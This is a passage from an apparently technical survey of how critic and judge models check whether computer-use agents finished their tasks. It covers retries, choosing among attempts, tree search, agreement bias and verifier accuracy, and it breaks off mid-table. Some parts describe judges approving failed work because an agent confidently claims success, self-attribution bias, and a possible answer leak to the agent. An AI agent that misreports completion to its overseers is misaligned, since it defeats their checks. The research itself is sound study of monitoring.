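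Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents*, tested retries of whole attempts without using the benchmark's answers. The benchmark was WebArena, which has 812 tasks on self-hosted websites. After each attempt by a GPT-4 agent, an evaluator model received the instruction, the list of actions and the final screenshot, and judged whether the task had succeeded. If the evaluator judged that it had failed, the agent wrote a reflection on the attempt and tried again, up to three times. The evaluators' judgments matched the benchmark's own checks on 74% to 82% of attempts.

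With GPT-4V as evaluator, the success rate rose from 15.6% by 29% in relative terms, a gain of about 4.5 points, or 37 tasks. A weaker evaluator built from open models gave a relative gain of 16%. Pan and colleagues also ran the loop with the benchmark's own checks as the signal, but only to find the upper limit. They did not report second attempts without a reflection, so the gain may come from the reflections or simply from the extra tries.

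They also noticed that wrongly rejecting a success did more damage than missing a failure, because the agent nearly always failed when it had to redo a task it had already completed. This is unsurprising for an agent that fails 84% of its tasks, but a stronger agent restarting from the same state would usually succeed again.

The effect of a plain retry can be worked out from the recovery and disruption rates, though none of these papers does so. Let x be the share of all tasks that fail in one run and succeed in the next. If the runs are independent and start from the same state, the share that succeeds first and then fails is also x. A judge that flags a share s of failures and f of successes, and triggers a fresh attempt each time, then changes the success rate by

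Δ = (s − f)·x

Any judge that flags failures at a higher rate than successes therefore helps, provided it is no worse at telling them apart on tasks whose outcome varies between runs. The repeated runs of Claude Sonnet 4.6 on OSWorld put x between 4.5% and 9%. A judge with s = 0.8 and f = 0.2 would raise the success rate by 2.7 to 5.4 percentage points, and a perfect judge would raise it by 4.5 to 9. One retry can gain more than this only if the critic's advice makes the second attempt more likely to succeed than a fresh one.

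### A critic without the agent's reasoning

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reflect, Revise, Reuse*, tried to improve the next attempt with a critic that works only from what happened on the screen. Their agent, EvoSkill-GUI, keeps a folder of notes for each kind of task, with a plan, alternative ways to find buttons and fields, rules for handling interruptions, and records of past failures. It can edit the notes during a run.

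After a failed run, the same model acts as critic in a separate session. It receives the request, the actions, up to eight screenshots and some text descriptions of the screen, but not the agent's reasoning or notes. It identifies the step where the run went wrong and the cause, and suggests what to do differently. The agent then edits its notes and retries the task, at most twice.

In one run, the agent had to email an interview invitation with the candidate's CV attached. It found the file by name but moved on to the email without opening or attaching the file. The critic identified the missing steps, the agent added them to its plan, and the second attempt succeeded.

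The tests used phone tasks from MobileWorld, with Qwen3.6-Plus as the model. The percentages correspond to 105 tasks.

| Version | Success | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One plain attempt | 53.3% | 56 |
| Three plain attempts, any success counts | 62.8% | 66 |
| EvoSkill-GUI without the isolation of the critic | 61.0% | 64 |
| EvoSkill-GUI | 69.5% | 73 |

The system solved nine more tasks when the critic was isolated, and without isolation it did no better than three plain attempts. StateAct's finish gate also withholds the agent's history, and this result directly supports that choice, though it comes from a single benchmark and model. The nine-task difference is significant under McNemar's test if no more than 21 tasks had different outcomes with and without isolation.

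EvoSkill-GUI solved seven more tasks than three plain attempts and used slightly fewer tokens, 94.75 million against 103 million. Part of that lead came from the first attempt, which had notes but no critique yet and solved 59 tasks, three more than the plain agent. The next two rounds added 13 or 14 tasks, since the paper gives the three-round total as 72 in one place and 73 in another, while two more plain attempts added ten. Retrying with advice after failed runs therefore gained three or four more tasks than retrying without it. The advice worked best on faulty plans, where the agent recovered 16 of 23 failures, and less well on misplaced clicks, where it recovered six of 12.

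It is also unclear whether the benchmark's answers were fully hidden. Chen and colleagues write that the critic never receives them, but their published critic prompt has an optional field for the environment's verdict. In another example, the agent had to add up the three most expensive items in a shopping cart and twice answered 2657. The failure note from the second attempt, reproduced in the paper, contains the correct total, 13186. The agent then gave this total on its third attempt in 11 steps, after taking 25 and 28 steps on the first two.

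If the benchmark's verdict decided which runs to repeat, as in the reasoning tests by Kim and colleagues, the loop could not turn a success into a failure. Some evidence suggests that the critic decided instead, since in at least four cases it passed a failed task and ended the loop too early. In a manual audit, 115 of the critic's 143 judgements on failed tasks were correct. The audit left out successful runs, so it did not measure how often the critic wrongly rejected them.

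Feedback can also draw on several attempts at once. In *ReGE* (2026), a judge without access to the success labels picks the attempt most likely to be correct. A new agent then receives that attempt and is told to follow it but verify each part. In another version, an agent reads several attempts and writes guidance for the new attempt.

### Behavior Judge

Choosing among finished attempts doesn't need advice that the agent can act on. The judge only has to recognise the best one. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues built Behavior Judge for this purpose, in the same paper in which they removed Agent S2's planner. It works in four steps:

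1. One or more models attempt the task several times, each on its own copy of the same starting machine.
2. For every action, a model receives the screenshots from before and after and writes down what changed. The harness marks the position of each click on the first screenshot and adds an enlarged view of that area to the second. It waits three seconds before taking the second screenshot, so that slow pages can load.
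3. The harness joins these facts into a short account of the attempt, between the first and last screenshots.
4. A judge receives all the accounts together as a multiple-choice question, compares them, and picks one.

Like EvoSkill-GUI, the accounts leave out the agent's own reasoning. If an agent clicks "Save" and wrongly assumes that the file is saved, the account should record that nothing changed.

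The main test used OSWorld's 361 tasks with a limit of 100 steps per attempt.

| Agent S3's backbone | One attempt | Ten attempts, each scored alone | Ten attempts, compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 49.8% | 50.4% | 60.2% |
| GPT-5 | 62.6% | not given | 69.9% |
| GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, five attempts each | not given | not given | 72.6% |

The gain with GPT-5 is 26 tasks, far more than the variation between single runs. In the middle column, a judge adapted from a system for web tasks scored each attempt from 1 to 5, and the harness kept the highest-scoring attempt, which was hardly better than making a single attempt. With independent scores, many attempts probably tie, and a small difference in strictness between two calls can decide which one is chosen. A judge that receives all the attempts together can look for the step where they differ.

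Success also depended on the form of the evidence the judge saw. When the judge compared GPT-5 Mini's attempts using written accounts of what each action changed, success was 60.2%. It was 56.8% with captions of individual screenshots, 56.0% with a sample of screenshots, and 55.0% with short summaries. Scoring each attempt separately gave 50.4%. Asking the judge to compare attempts in pairs, with the winner going on to the next round, was no better than asking a single question about all of them.

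Part of the gain for GPT-5 Mini comes from using a stronger model, GPT-5, as the judge. The GPT-5 result is closer to self-critique. A further experiment separates the effect of self-critique from that of a stronger judge, using the open model Qwen3-VL-30B, which averaged 33.3% success over ten runs. When Qwen also wrote the accounts and judged its own attempts, success rose to 40.9%. When GPT-5 did both instead, success on the same attempts was 51.5%. Self-critique therefore raised success by less than half as much as critique by GPT-5.

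Smaller tests on other systems used three attempts with GPT-5. Success rose from 50.2% to 56.6% on WindowsAgentArena, a gain of ten tasks, and from 68.1% to 71.6% on AndroidWorld, a gain of four tasks.

### The gap to the best available attempt

If every attempt had an independent 62.6% chance of success on every task, ten attempts would almost always include a good one. The real attempts fail together much more often. Among the ten attempts with GPT-5, there were 159 tasks with at least one success and at least one failure. The published scores imply that about 128 other tasks succeeded every time and about 74 never did. The judge can change the result only on the mixed tasks:

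success rate = A + M·j

- A is the share of tasks that every attempt solves, here about 35%.
- M is the share of mixed tasks, 44%.
- j is the share of mixed tasks on which the judge picks a successful attempt.

According to the benchmark's scripts, Behavior Judge chose a successful attempt on 78.4% of the mixed tasks (those with both successful and failed attempts), which gives the observed overall success rate of 69.9%. Picking at random would have given about 62% overall, since successful attempts outnumber failed ones on the mixed tasks. A perfect judge would have reached about 79%, so Behavior Judge achieved a little over 40% of the possible improvement over random choice.

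Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues then reviewed the 35 mixed tasks on which the script marked the chosen attempt as wrong. They concluded that the choice was right on most of them, because a script often accepts only one of several valid solutions, and raised the judge's accuracy to 92.8%. This figure is probably too high, since they reviewed only the choices that the script had rejected, which could only raise it. Scripts do make such errors, however. *SeekJudge* (2026) describes a blind human check of about 1,000 attempts on which a model judge and the benchmark's rule disagreed, and people sided with the judge more often.

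Eight of the 12 remaining errors came from inaccurate accounts of what the agent had done. In one, the agent set a photo's vibrancy to −17, but the account omitted the minus sign and recorded an improvement. In the other four errors, the agent used code for part of the task and then overwrote the result by hand. Such runs produce a long list of visible changes, and the judge chose them over correct runs that finished in one step of code.

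Adding models with different strengths gives a more varied set of attempts to choose from, but can also make choosing harder. The next table shows Behavior Judge's results with four attempts in total.

| Models | Judge's choice | At least one success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 57.0% | 68.2% |
| GPT-5 | 66.5% | 74.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.9% | 74.5% |
| GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 | 71.6% | 79.1% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 | 68.4% | 80.5% |

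The mixture of all four models had the most tasks with a successful attempt, but the judge did worse with it than with Opus alone. Small differences in this table may be noise, because another test of four GPT-5 attempts gave 68.0% instead of 66.5%, and adding a fifth attempt in that test lowered the score to 66.9%.

The judge's prompt also contains rules suited to OSWorld, for example that an agent must close Chrome's settings tab for a change to take effect. A judge for ordinary users would need different rules and might be less accurate.

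### Equal budgets and cost

Ten attempts of 100 steps use up to ten times as many steps as one attempt, so Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also compared ways to divide the same total number of steps. With a small total, a single agent did best, because splitting the steps left each attempt too short to finish. Four attempts sharing 200 steps scored 4.25 points more than a single agent that was allowed half as many steps. The largest gain in this test, 6.38 points, came from ten attempts sharing 1,000 steps.

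It therefore makes sense to give one agent enough steps to finish before adding more attempts. Most of the gain comes early, and raising the budget from 200 steps to 1,000 added about two points.

One GPT-5 attempt cost $0.72 per task on average, writing the accounts cost $0.11, and the judge's choice cost $0.03. The paper doesn't specify whether the $0.11 covers one attempt or all ten, so the whole procedure costs between $7.34 and $8.33 per task. That is ten to twelve times the cost of a single attempt, and between $90 and $105 for each additional task solved. Most of the money goes on the nine attempts the judge rejects.

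Attempts can run in parallel, so the user doesn't have to wait ten times as long. The median attempt took about ten minutes, producing the accounts took four, and the judgement took one. Producing the accounts while the agent works would shorten the wait.

### Choosing one action at a time

Choosing among proposed actions takes less computation than choosing among finished attempts. In *GTA1* (Yang, Li, Dai and colleagues, 2025), a planner proposes several next actions at each step. A judge, which can be the same model, picks one, and a separate model finds the exact point to click. Yang and colleagues argue that a GUI agent can't try out whole sequences of actions in advance, as a program for mathematics can, because many GUI actions are irreversible.

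With OpenAI's o3 as both planner and judge, eight proposals per step instead of one raised success on OSWorld from 41.3% to 43.4% with a limit of 50 steps, and from 43.4% to 45.2% with 100. Each gain is about seven or eight tasks, which could be due to chance in single runs. Eight proposals with 50 steps scored the same as one proposal with 100 steps. The proposals can run in parallel, so the extra calls allow a shorter run with the same score.

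Weaker agents benefit more. UI-TARS-1.5-7B with 32 proposals and only 15 steps did better than the same model with one proposal and 100 steps.

A judge of proposed actions, like any critic that runs before the action, has to predict what a click will do. It also commits the agent to one path. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues point out that an agent may keep choosing good steps on a difficult path when another would have been easier. Separate attempts at the task can take different paths.

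If the machine can be copied, the judge can see what each action does instead of predicting it. An experiment in *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model When Conditioned on Tutorials* (2026) runs each proposed action on its own virtual machine, restored to the agent's current state, and can continue from there for several steps. A judge compares the outcomes, and the harness executes only the first action of the best run on the main machine.

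### Searching a tree of actions

*Agent Alpha* (Tang, Chen and Lan, 2026) extends this idea to a full search, in which the agent can go back to an earlier state and try different actions. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method known from board-game programs. Each node of the tree is a state of the computer, and each branch is an action.

In every round, the search follows the most promising branches to a state it hasn't explored yet. The model proposes up to five actions there, and the harness drops near-duplicates, such as two clicks on the same button that are two pixels apart. It then executes the others. A judge receives the resulting screens together and gives each action a score from −1 to 1. The search chooses among branches with the rule

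value(a) = Q(a) + c·√(N / (n(a) + 1))

Here Q(a) is the best score found anywhere beyond action a, n(a) is the number of times the search has tried a, N is the total number of tries from that state, and c is a constant. The second term is large for actions the search has rarely tried, so it occasionally returns to them. The search stops when the task is solved or after 20 rounds.

Agent Alpha scored 77.3% on OSWorld with GPT-5.2, while Behavior Judge scored 72.6% with GPT-5 and Opus 4.5. Agent Alpha's newer model could account for the difference. A second test used GPT-5 Mini for both agents.

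| Agent, both with GPT-5 Mini | Success | Average time per solved task |
|---|---|---|
| Best of three attempts, up to 30 steps each | 54.3% | 313 seconds |
| Agent Alpha | 64.3% | 1,117 seconds |

Agent Alpha solved 56 of the 165 tasks that the best-of-three method failed. Judging from the totals, it also failed about 20 that the best-of-three method solved. McNemar's test gives χ² = 17 for these counts, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

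But the budgets were not equal. Tang and colleagues describe the compute as comparable, but the search took 3.6 times as long. Ten attempts with GPT-5 Mini reached 60.2% under Behavior Judge, which reduces the lead to four points, or 15 tasks. That comparison isn't exact either, because each attempt had 100 steps and GPT-5 was the judge.

Comparing actions also helped the judge in Agent Alpha's search. When the judge scored each action separately, success fell from 64.3% to 58.0%. Rating an action by the average score of the steps after it, instead of the best score, lowered success to 45.4%, because one good route can lie among many bad ones. As with Behavior Judge, some of the success rate may depend on prompts that suit the benchmark, since Agent Alpha's instructions warn that a strict program will check the result, often by looking at web addresses and file names.

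### Machines that can be reset

Each OSWorld task starts from a saved snapshot of a virtual machine, as *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) describes. Selection among attempts and tree search work there because the harness can restore the snapshot repeatedly. A person's own computer usually has no such snapshot.

| Method | What the harness must restore | Effect on a live desktop without copies |
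|---|---|---|
| Choice among proposed actions | nothing | works as on the benchmark |
| Retry after critique | the starting state, before each new attempt | the new attempt begins with the old one's mistakes |
| Choice among finished attempts | the starting state, once per attempt | attempts overwrite one another's work |
| Tree search | every state it returns to | the agent can't go back |

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues note that even when each attempt runs on its own copy of the desktop, attempts can still interfere through shared online services, such as email, cloud storage or a shopping cart. If the task is to send an invoice, ten attempts may send ten invoices, and choosing the best attempt doesn't unsend the other nine invoices. Behavior Judge is therefore unsuitable for tasks that have effects outside the desktop, unless the harness can delay those actions until the judge has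 chosen.

The harness must also bring the user's real machine to the same state as the winning copy. If the user has kept working, the harness has to merge two sets of changes or repeat the winning actions on a desktop that has changed.

Restoring a state isn't perfectly reliable even in a laboratory. The experiment with parallel virtual machines found mismatches in 2,298 of 237,709 states, or 0.97%. If mismatches were independent, about a quarter of 30-step runs would contain at least one. Tang and colleagues list errors in rebuilding earlier states among the three main causes of Agent Alpha's remaining failures.

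## How accurately models judge task completion

Completion gates, retries and selection among attempts all depend on a judge that can tell a finished task from an unfinished one. Researchers can test a judge without running an agent by comparing its verdicts on recorded attempts with success or failure labels from the benchmark's script or human reviewers. Most models that judge from screenshots approve failed attempts more often than they reject successful ones.

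### Two kinds of error

Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts, of which 60 succeed and 40 fail. A judge approves 54 of the successes and 20 of the failures.

- Recall is the share of successes that the judge approves, 54/60 = 90%.
- The false positive rate is the share of failures that it approves, 20/40 = 50%. Failure detection is the remaining share, also 50% here.
- Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right, (54 + 20)/100 = 74%.

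A judge's accuracy also depends on how often the agent succeeds. If the agent succeeded on 86% of attempts, a judge that recognized 90% of successes and 50% of failures would be right on 0.86 × 90% + 0.14 × 50%, or 84% of attempts. A judge that approved every attempt would be right on 86% but would catch no failures.

When a completion critic approves a failed attempt, the run ends as it would have without a critic, so a high false positive rate removes the critic's benefit but doesn't lower the success rate. Low recall can lower the success rate, because when the critic rejects a successful attempt, the agent has to carry on, which uses up steps and may break a correct result.

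### Agreement bias

Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025) introduced the term "agreement bias" in *Let's Think in Two Steps* for the tendency of models acting as judges to approve flawed behaviour. They collected about 1,300 task attempts from an agent built on Gemini 2.5 Flash in VisualWebArena and from UI-TARS-1.5-7B in OSWorld. Twelve models judged these attempts from the screenshots and actions, without seeing the agent's reasoning. The judges could answer "success", "partial success" or "failure", and only "success" counted as approval.

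The paper's tables show failure detection rates below the 50% minimum given in its summary. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite detected 34% of the failed attempts while approving 96% of the successful ones. Even GPT-5, the best of the twelve models, missed 22% of the failures.

Changing the scoring template didn't remove the bias. Andrade and colleagues tried 28 templates, including worded scales, scores from 1 to 10, true-or-false statements, and options in a different order. The judges mostly chose answers near the top of the scale and rarely used an "uncertain" option when it was available. On a confidence scale, 74% of the VisualWebArena attempts received a score in the top tenth of the range, although only 47% had succeeded. The bias was worse when the only options were "success" and "failure".

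More reasoning helped a little and majority voting hardly at all. The table shows failure detection by Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Judge | VisualWebArena | OSWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning before the verdict | 47% | 63% |
| Majority of eight such verdicts | 48% | 62% |
| Maximum thinking budget | 55% | 73% |
| Majority of eight with maximum thinking | 55% | 71% |
| Two-step method, without thinking | 71% | 81% |

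Voting fails here because a majority vote favors whichever verdict the judge gives more often. Only 48% of the verdicts sampled on failed VisualWebArena attempts were right, and on attempts where the judge is usually wrong, more votes make a wrong result more likely.

The bias is worse when the agent is strong. Gemini 2.5 Flash detected 47% of the failures of an agent built on the same model, but 63% of the failures of agents built on Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o. The weaker agents' failures may be easier to recognise, so this doesn't prove that a model favours its own work. However, *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that models rate the same work more favourably when the conversation presents it as their own.

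Weak agents can also make a judge look better than it is. On OSWorld attempts of more than 30 steps, judges detected 89% of failures, compared with 41% on attempts of ten steps or fewer. Only 2% of the long attempts succeeded, and in many the agent had visibly gone wrong, for instance by opening one irrelevant application after another. A strong agent's long failures would look much more like successes.

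### Describing success before seeing the attempt

Andrade and colleagues' remedy, self-grounded verification, splits the judgement into two model calls. In the first, the model receives the task and the starting screenshot and describes how people typically complete such a task. In the second, it receives this description and the whole attempt, and gives a verdict after reasoning about them. If the task is to buy the cheapest product in a category, the description will probably mention comparing prices. The judge is then more likely to reject the attempt if the agent buys the first search result.

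| Judge | Recall, one step → two steps | Failure detection, one step → two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96% → 90% | 34% → 51% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 96% → 92% | 40% → 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% → 88% | 55% → 76% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% → 87% | 64% → 78% |
| GPT-5 | 86% → 85% | 78% → 87% |

Failure detection rises by 9 to 25 points in these rows, while recall falls by 1 to 6 points. Some of the lost recall comes from attempts that the script accepts but a careful person might reject, such as buying the first result when it happens to be the cheapest.

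Most of the gain came from having the model write its description of success and its verdict in separate calls. When it wrote both in a single reply, failure detection on VisualWebArena rose only from 47% to 49%. Splitting the same prompt into two calls raised it to 67%, and using a dedicated prompt for the description raised it to 71%. When the attempt was already in its context, the model tended to describe success in a way that matched what the agent had done.

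The description doesn't have to be very good. Detection was 69% when a weaker model wrote it and 68% when random noise was added. But the planner's inaccurate criteria did hurt CUAWright's verifier. One possible reason is that the two-step prompt includes a warning that the description may be wrong or irrelevant and an instruction to use it selectively, whereas a verifier that treats written criteria as a checklist has no such protection.

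### The same judges in a running agent

Andrade and colleagues then used Gemini 2.5 Flash as a critic for the two agents. They ran it either when an agent claimed to have finished or every five steps, and passed its feedback to the agent. The figures are average success rates over three runs.

| Agent | Critic runs | No critic | Ordinary judge | Two-step judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, VisualWebArena | at completion | 45.0% | 46.1% | 54.0% |
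| Gemini 2.5 Flash, VisualWebArena | every five steps | 45.0% | 46.9% | 54.9% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, OSWorld | at completion | 21.7% | 23.4% | 24.9% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, OSWorld | every five steps | 21.7% | 24.3% | 26.5% |

The two-step critic raised task success by nine points on VisualWebArena, where it checked at completion, and by five on OSWorld, where it checked every five steps. An ordinary critic raised it by one point on VisualWebArena and almost three on OSWorld. The two-step method therefore accounts for nearly all of the gain on VisualWebArena and about two points, or eight tasks, on OSWorld. The agent and critic share a model on VisualWebArena, so that result is a clear success for self-critique. The two-step critic raised token use to 2.2 times the agent's own, compared with 1.5 times for the ordinary critic.

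The result was similar but smaller with a weaker model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. On VisualWebArena, the ordinary judge left its success rate at 36%, and the two-step judge raised it by three points. In a robotics test with 50 trials, the ordinary judge lowered a robot arm's success rate from 24% to 16%, while the two-step judge raised it to 32%. When agents reflected on failed attempts and retried, three rounds with the two-step judge raised success on VisualWebArena by up to 10 points, while the ordinary judge raised it very little. Using the benchmark's own scoring instead of a judge raised it by up to 21 points.

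The paper reports that feedback from the two-step judge turned failures into successes on 10% of all VisualWebArena tasks. The judge also wrongly rejected successful attempts on 7.4% of tasks. The agent still finished correctly on most of these (6.6% of all tasks) and failed on the rest (0.8%). The net gain matches the nine points in the table.

These counts give rough values for the two factors that an accuracy test leaves out. Without the judge, the agent failed 55% of tasks. The judge detected 71% of those failures, or about 39 per 100 tasks, and the agent repaired 10 of those 39 (about 26%). The judge also wrongly rejected 7.4 successes per 100 tasks, and the agent spoiled 0.8 of them (about 11%).

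The ordinary judge detected 47% of the same agent's failures, and these detected failures made up 26% of all tasks. If the agent had repaired them at the same rate as with the other judge, success should have risen by about six points. It rose by one point, and the agent repaired only about one in twenty of the flagged failures. The ordinary judge may have caught mainly obvious failures that the agent couldn't fix anyway, or its advice may have been less useful. Either way, the difference in accuracy between the two judges explains only part of the difference in task success.

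### Tests against human labels

*Let's Think in Two Steps* takes its labels from benchmark scripts, while two other tests use human reviewers. *CUARewardBench* (2025), from Tencent's Youtu-Agent Team, contains 272 OSWorld attempts by seven agents. Reviewers judged 139 of the attempts successful. The team tested seven open models with three prompts, two of which asked for a verdict on the whole attempt.

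The best judge, GLM-4.5V, was right on 82% of attempts with one prompt and 80% with the other. The first prompt asked only whether the task had succeeded, and the judge approved 93% of successes and 29% of failures. The second also asked for redundant steps and the first error, which made the judge stricter, and it approved 77% of successes and 17% of failures. Training on screen control didn't reliably improve accuracy. GUI-Owl-32B, the model behind Mobile-Agent-v3's reflector, was slightly less accurate than the general model it was trained from.

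The team also combined three judges and accepted a verdict only if all three agreed. Approvals were then right 90% of the time and rejections 93% of the time, but about a third of the attempts got no verdict.

The single best judge made 53 errors with the stricter prompt. About 36% came from faulty reasoning, 30% from misread screens, 17% from misunderstood actions and 15% from missing knowledge of the software. In one case, the agent had correctly compressed an image to under 600 kilobytes, but no screenshot showed the file's size.

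*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these tests, with 27 models and 1,019 attempts on websites, phones, Ubuntu and Windows. Three annotators labelled each attempt, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. It also has a hard set of 284 attempts, mostly ones on which the annotators had disagreed.

| Judge | Recall | False positive rate | Accuracy | Accuracy, hard set |
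|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91% | 11% | 89.7% | 69.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 20% | 87.7% | 59.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | 20% | 87.0% | 57.0% |
| GPT-4o | 97% | 31% | 81.0% | 39.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 100% | 54% | 69.4% | 31.1% |

Stronger models are much less lenient than the ones Andrade and colleagues tested, but they still err toward approval. Wrong approvals outnumbered wrong rejections three to one across all judges and about two to one among the best judges. On the hard set, where 70% of attempts are failures, the best judge only matched the score of a judge that always answers "failure".

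The judges relied heavily on the agent's written record. Removing the text of the agent's reasoning and actions lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on average and changed 23% of the verdicts. Giving the judges different screenshots changed accuracy by less than half a point. The typical failure that judges miss is therefore one that ends with a confident claim of success. Removing only the reasoning lowered accuracy by 1.8 points. EvoSkill-GUI solved more tasks when its critic couldn't read the agent's reasoning, so hiding the reasoning may be worth a small loss in average accuracy if doing so removes a misleading claim.

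Sun, Cheng and colleagues also found that extra reasoning helped weak judges but barely helped the best ones. A vote among the top three judges was only about one point better than the best single judge, because they tended to misjudge the same attempts. Cost is a problem for training, which needs millions of verdicts, but less so for a deployed critic. Claude Opus 4.8 judged the whole set for about $100, or ten cents per attempt.

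### The Universal Verifier

A better-designed judge can make far fewer wrong approvals than its model alone would suggest. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, published in April, describe the Universal Verifier, a Microsoft system for judging web tasks. They built it on four principles:

- The criteria must be specific and must not overlap. The verifier writes them from the task alone, before any model call has seen the attempt. Earlier versions added requirements that the user had never stated, or penalised one mistake under several criteria.
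- The verifier scores the process and the outcome separately. An agent that does everything right and then meets a login wall gets full marks for the process and fails on the outcome.
- It distinguishes failures the agent could have avoided, such as choosing the wrong product, from those it couldn't, such as an item being out of stock.
- It uses evidence from the whole attempt. One model call per screenshot rates the screenshot's relevance to every criterion, and later calls examine only the most relevant ones for each.

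The verifier also scores the criteria with and without the screenshots to catch claims the agent made up. It checks separately for unrequested side effects, such as an extra item in the shopping cart. A typical attempt with 47 screenshots needs about 65 model calls.

Rosset and colleagues tested it on CUAVerifierBench, which contains attempts by Microsoft's small web agent Fara-7B with human labels for process and outcome. They measure agreement with Cohen's κ, which corrects for agreement by chance. In the example with 100 attempts, the judge approves 74 and the agent succeeds on 60. If the verdicts were unrelated to the outcomes, the two would still match on 0.74 × 0.60 + 0.26 × 0.40, or 55%, of attempts. They actually match on 74%, so κ = (0.74 − 0.55)/(1 − 0.55) = 0.42.

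The table compares the Universal Verifier with two earlier judges for web tasks, WebVoyager's evaluator and WebJudge, on the outcome labels. In-house experts labelled the set of 140 attempts, and outside annotators labelled the set of 106.

| Verifier and model | κ, 140 / 106 attempts | False positive rate | Successes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 0.31 / 0.13 | 45% / 60% | 24% / 12% |
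| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 0.43 / 0.36 | 10% / 28% | 44% / 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 0.44 / 0.26 | 22% / 40% | 33% / 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 0.33 / 0.31 | 7% / 26% | 57% / 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 0.64 / 0.58 | 1% / 8% | 32% / 31% |

Giving the older judges a newer model made them stricter, but they rejected more successes. With the same model, the Universal Verifier approved fewer failures and rejected fewer successes than they did on the set of 140 attempts. On the set of 106, it approved far fewer failures but rejected more successes than WebVoyager's evaluator and slightly more than WebJudge. Its κ was higher on both sets, so its design accounts for much of the gain.

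The paper concludes that the verifier agrees with people about as often as they agree with each other, since κ between two annotators was 0.53 to 0.57. That comparison is generous to the verifier, because its κ with annotators who hadn't seen its reasoning was only 0.39. After reading the reasoning, the annotators changed 17% of their outcome labels, nearly always from success to failure, and κ rose to 0.63. The verifier may have pointed out real mistakes they had missed, but some annotators may just have deferred to it.

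The main concern with a completion critic is wrongly rejecting successful results. A verifier that almost never approves a failure but rejects about a third of correct results is well suited to selecting training data, where losing a success does little harm. A wrong rejection does more harm when it makes an agent redo correct work.

### Inspecting the machine

A better prompt doesn't help a judge when the screenshots lack the evidence it needs. In *OpenComputer* (2026), task-specific programs that read the application's state agreed with human reviewers on 113 of 120 tasks, while a model judge that could look up more screenshots agreed on 95. Such programs take work to write, though, and those written by the 19 models tested in *VerifierBench* (2026) rejected most invalid solutions but accepted only 21% to 70% of valid ones. Models thus tend to be too strict when they write a checking program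 in advance, although they tend to be too lenient when they judge from screenshots.

*VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, October 2026) lets the judge explore the application itself. After the attempt ends, the judge inspects the machine to learn which programs, folders and databases are present, and only then writes its list of requirements. It checks each requirement with read-only tools, such as a screenshot, a file read or a database query, and uses each result to choose the next check.

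Fixed rules then combine the findings. A requirement counts as met if a file, a database or another lasting record confirms it, and as unmet only if two separate checks contradict it. The agent's own report that it has finished can suggest where to look but doesn't count as confirmation. The verifier judges the attempt a success if all mandatory requirements are met, judges it a failure if any is unmet, and otherwise abstains.

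Gemini 3 Flash was both the agent and the judge, so this is self-critique in a fresh context. The table shows results on OSWorld, with abstentions counted as rejections.

| Judge | Recall | False positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks at the recorded attempt | 75.0% | 27.9% | 73.4% |
| Writes one checking program | 78.1% | 25.9% | 75.9% |
| VeriCUA | 71.3% | 13.9% | 79.5% |

VeriCUA halved the false positive rate but lost a few points of recall. It abstained on 22% of attempts and judged 88.7% of the rest correctly. Its false positive rates were 7.7% on AndroidWorld and 5.4% in the scientific programs of ScienceBoard, also the lowest of the three.

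The abstentions matter more than the paper's summary figures suggest. The published percentages imply that about 45% of the OSWorld attempts succeeded and that VeriCUA explicitly rejected only 2–3% of those successes. Almost all the successes it missed were abstentions. If a harness sent the agent back only after an explicit rejection, VeriCUA would catch about 68% of failures and wrongly reject under 3% of successes, compared with 72% and 25% for the judge that only looks.

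VeriCUA can also judge recorded attempts without access to the machine, but its gain there is less certain. It scored 87.2% on the OSReward set, against 82.2% for the ordinary judge in the VeriCUA paper. However, *OSReward* reports 87.0% for the same model with the simple prompt from that paper, which removes nearly all of the lead. On the hard set VeriCUA has a clear lead, at 70.4% against 57.0%.

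### Errors in the reference labels

When a script fails a correct attempt, a judge that accurately accepts it looks too lenient. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) manually audited Claude Sonnet 4.5's attempts on OSWorld-Verified. Every attempt the scripts had passed was correct, but one reviewer found 37 correct attempts that the scripts had failed, and another found 35. In one, the agent saved a picture as "Mount Huashan.jpg", which wasn't among the accepted file names. In another, it added a column in a valid position that the script didn't check.

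On the public leaderboard, Sonnet 4.5 fails about 134 of 361 tasks with 100 steps. If the audit covered a similar number of failures, a quarter of them were really successes, and a perfect judge would appear to have a false positive rate of about 25%. VeriCUA's 13.9% and its rivals' higher rates may therefore overstate how often these judges accept failed attempts. VisualWebArena's original scripts also rejected real successes, approving only 58% of the attempts that people judged successful. Andrade and colleagues corrected the scripts before their experiments, so this fault can't explain the bias they found on that benchmark.

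### What an accuracy test leaves out

An accurate critic can still lower the success rate, as the interventions on question-answering agents did. Critics that judged single actions with similar accuracy had very different effects on task completion. Accuracy alone doesn't determine how judges of whole attempts affect success either, because the outcome also depends on what the agent does after a verdict.

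To estimate how much this matters, the next table applies the 26% repair rate and 11% spoiling rate from VisualWebArena to other judges. It covers an agent that succeeds on 45% of tasks and one that succeeds on 86%.

| Judge | Failures rejected | Successes rejected | Change at 45% | Change at 86% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
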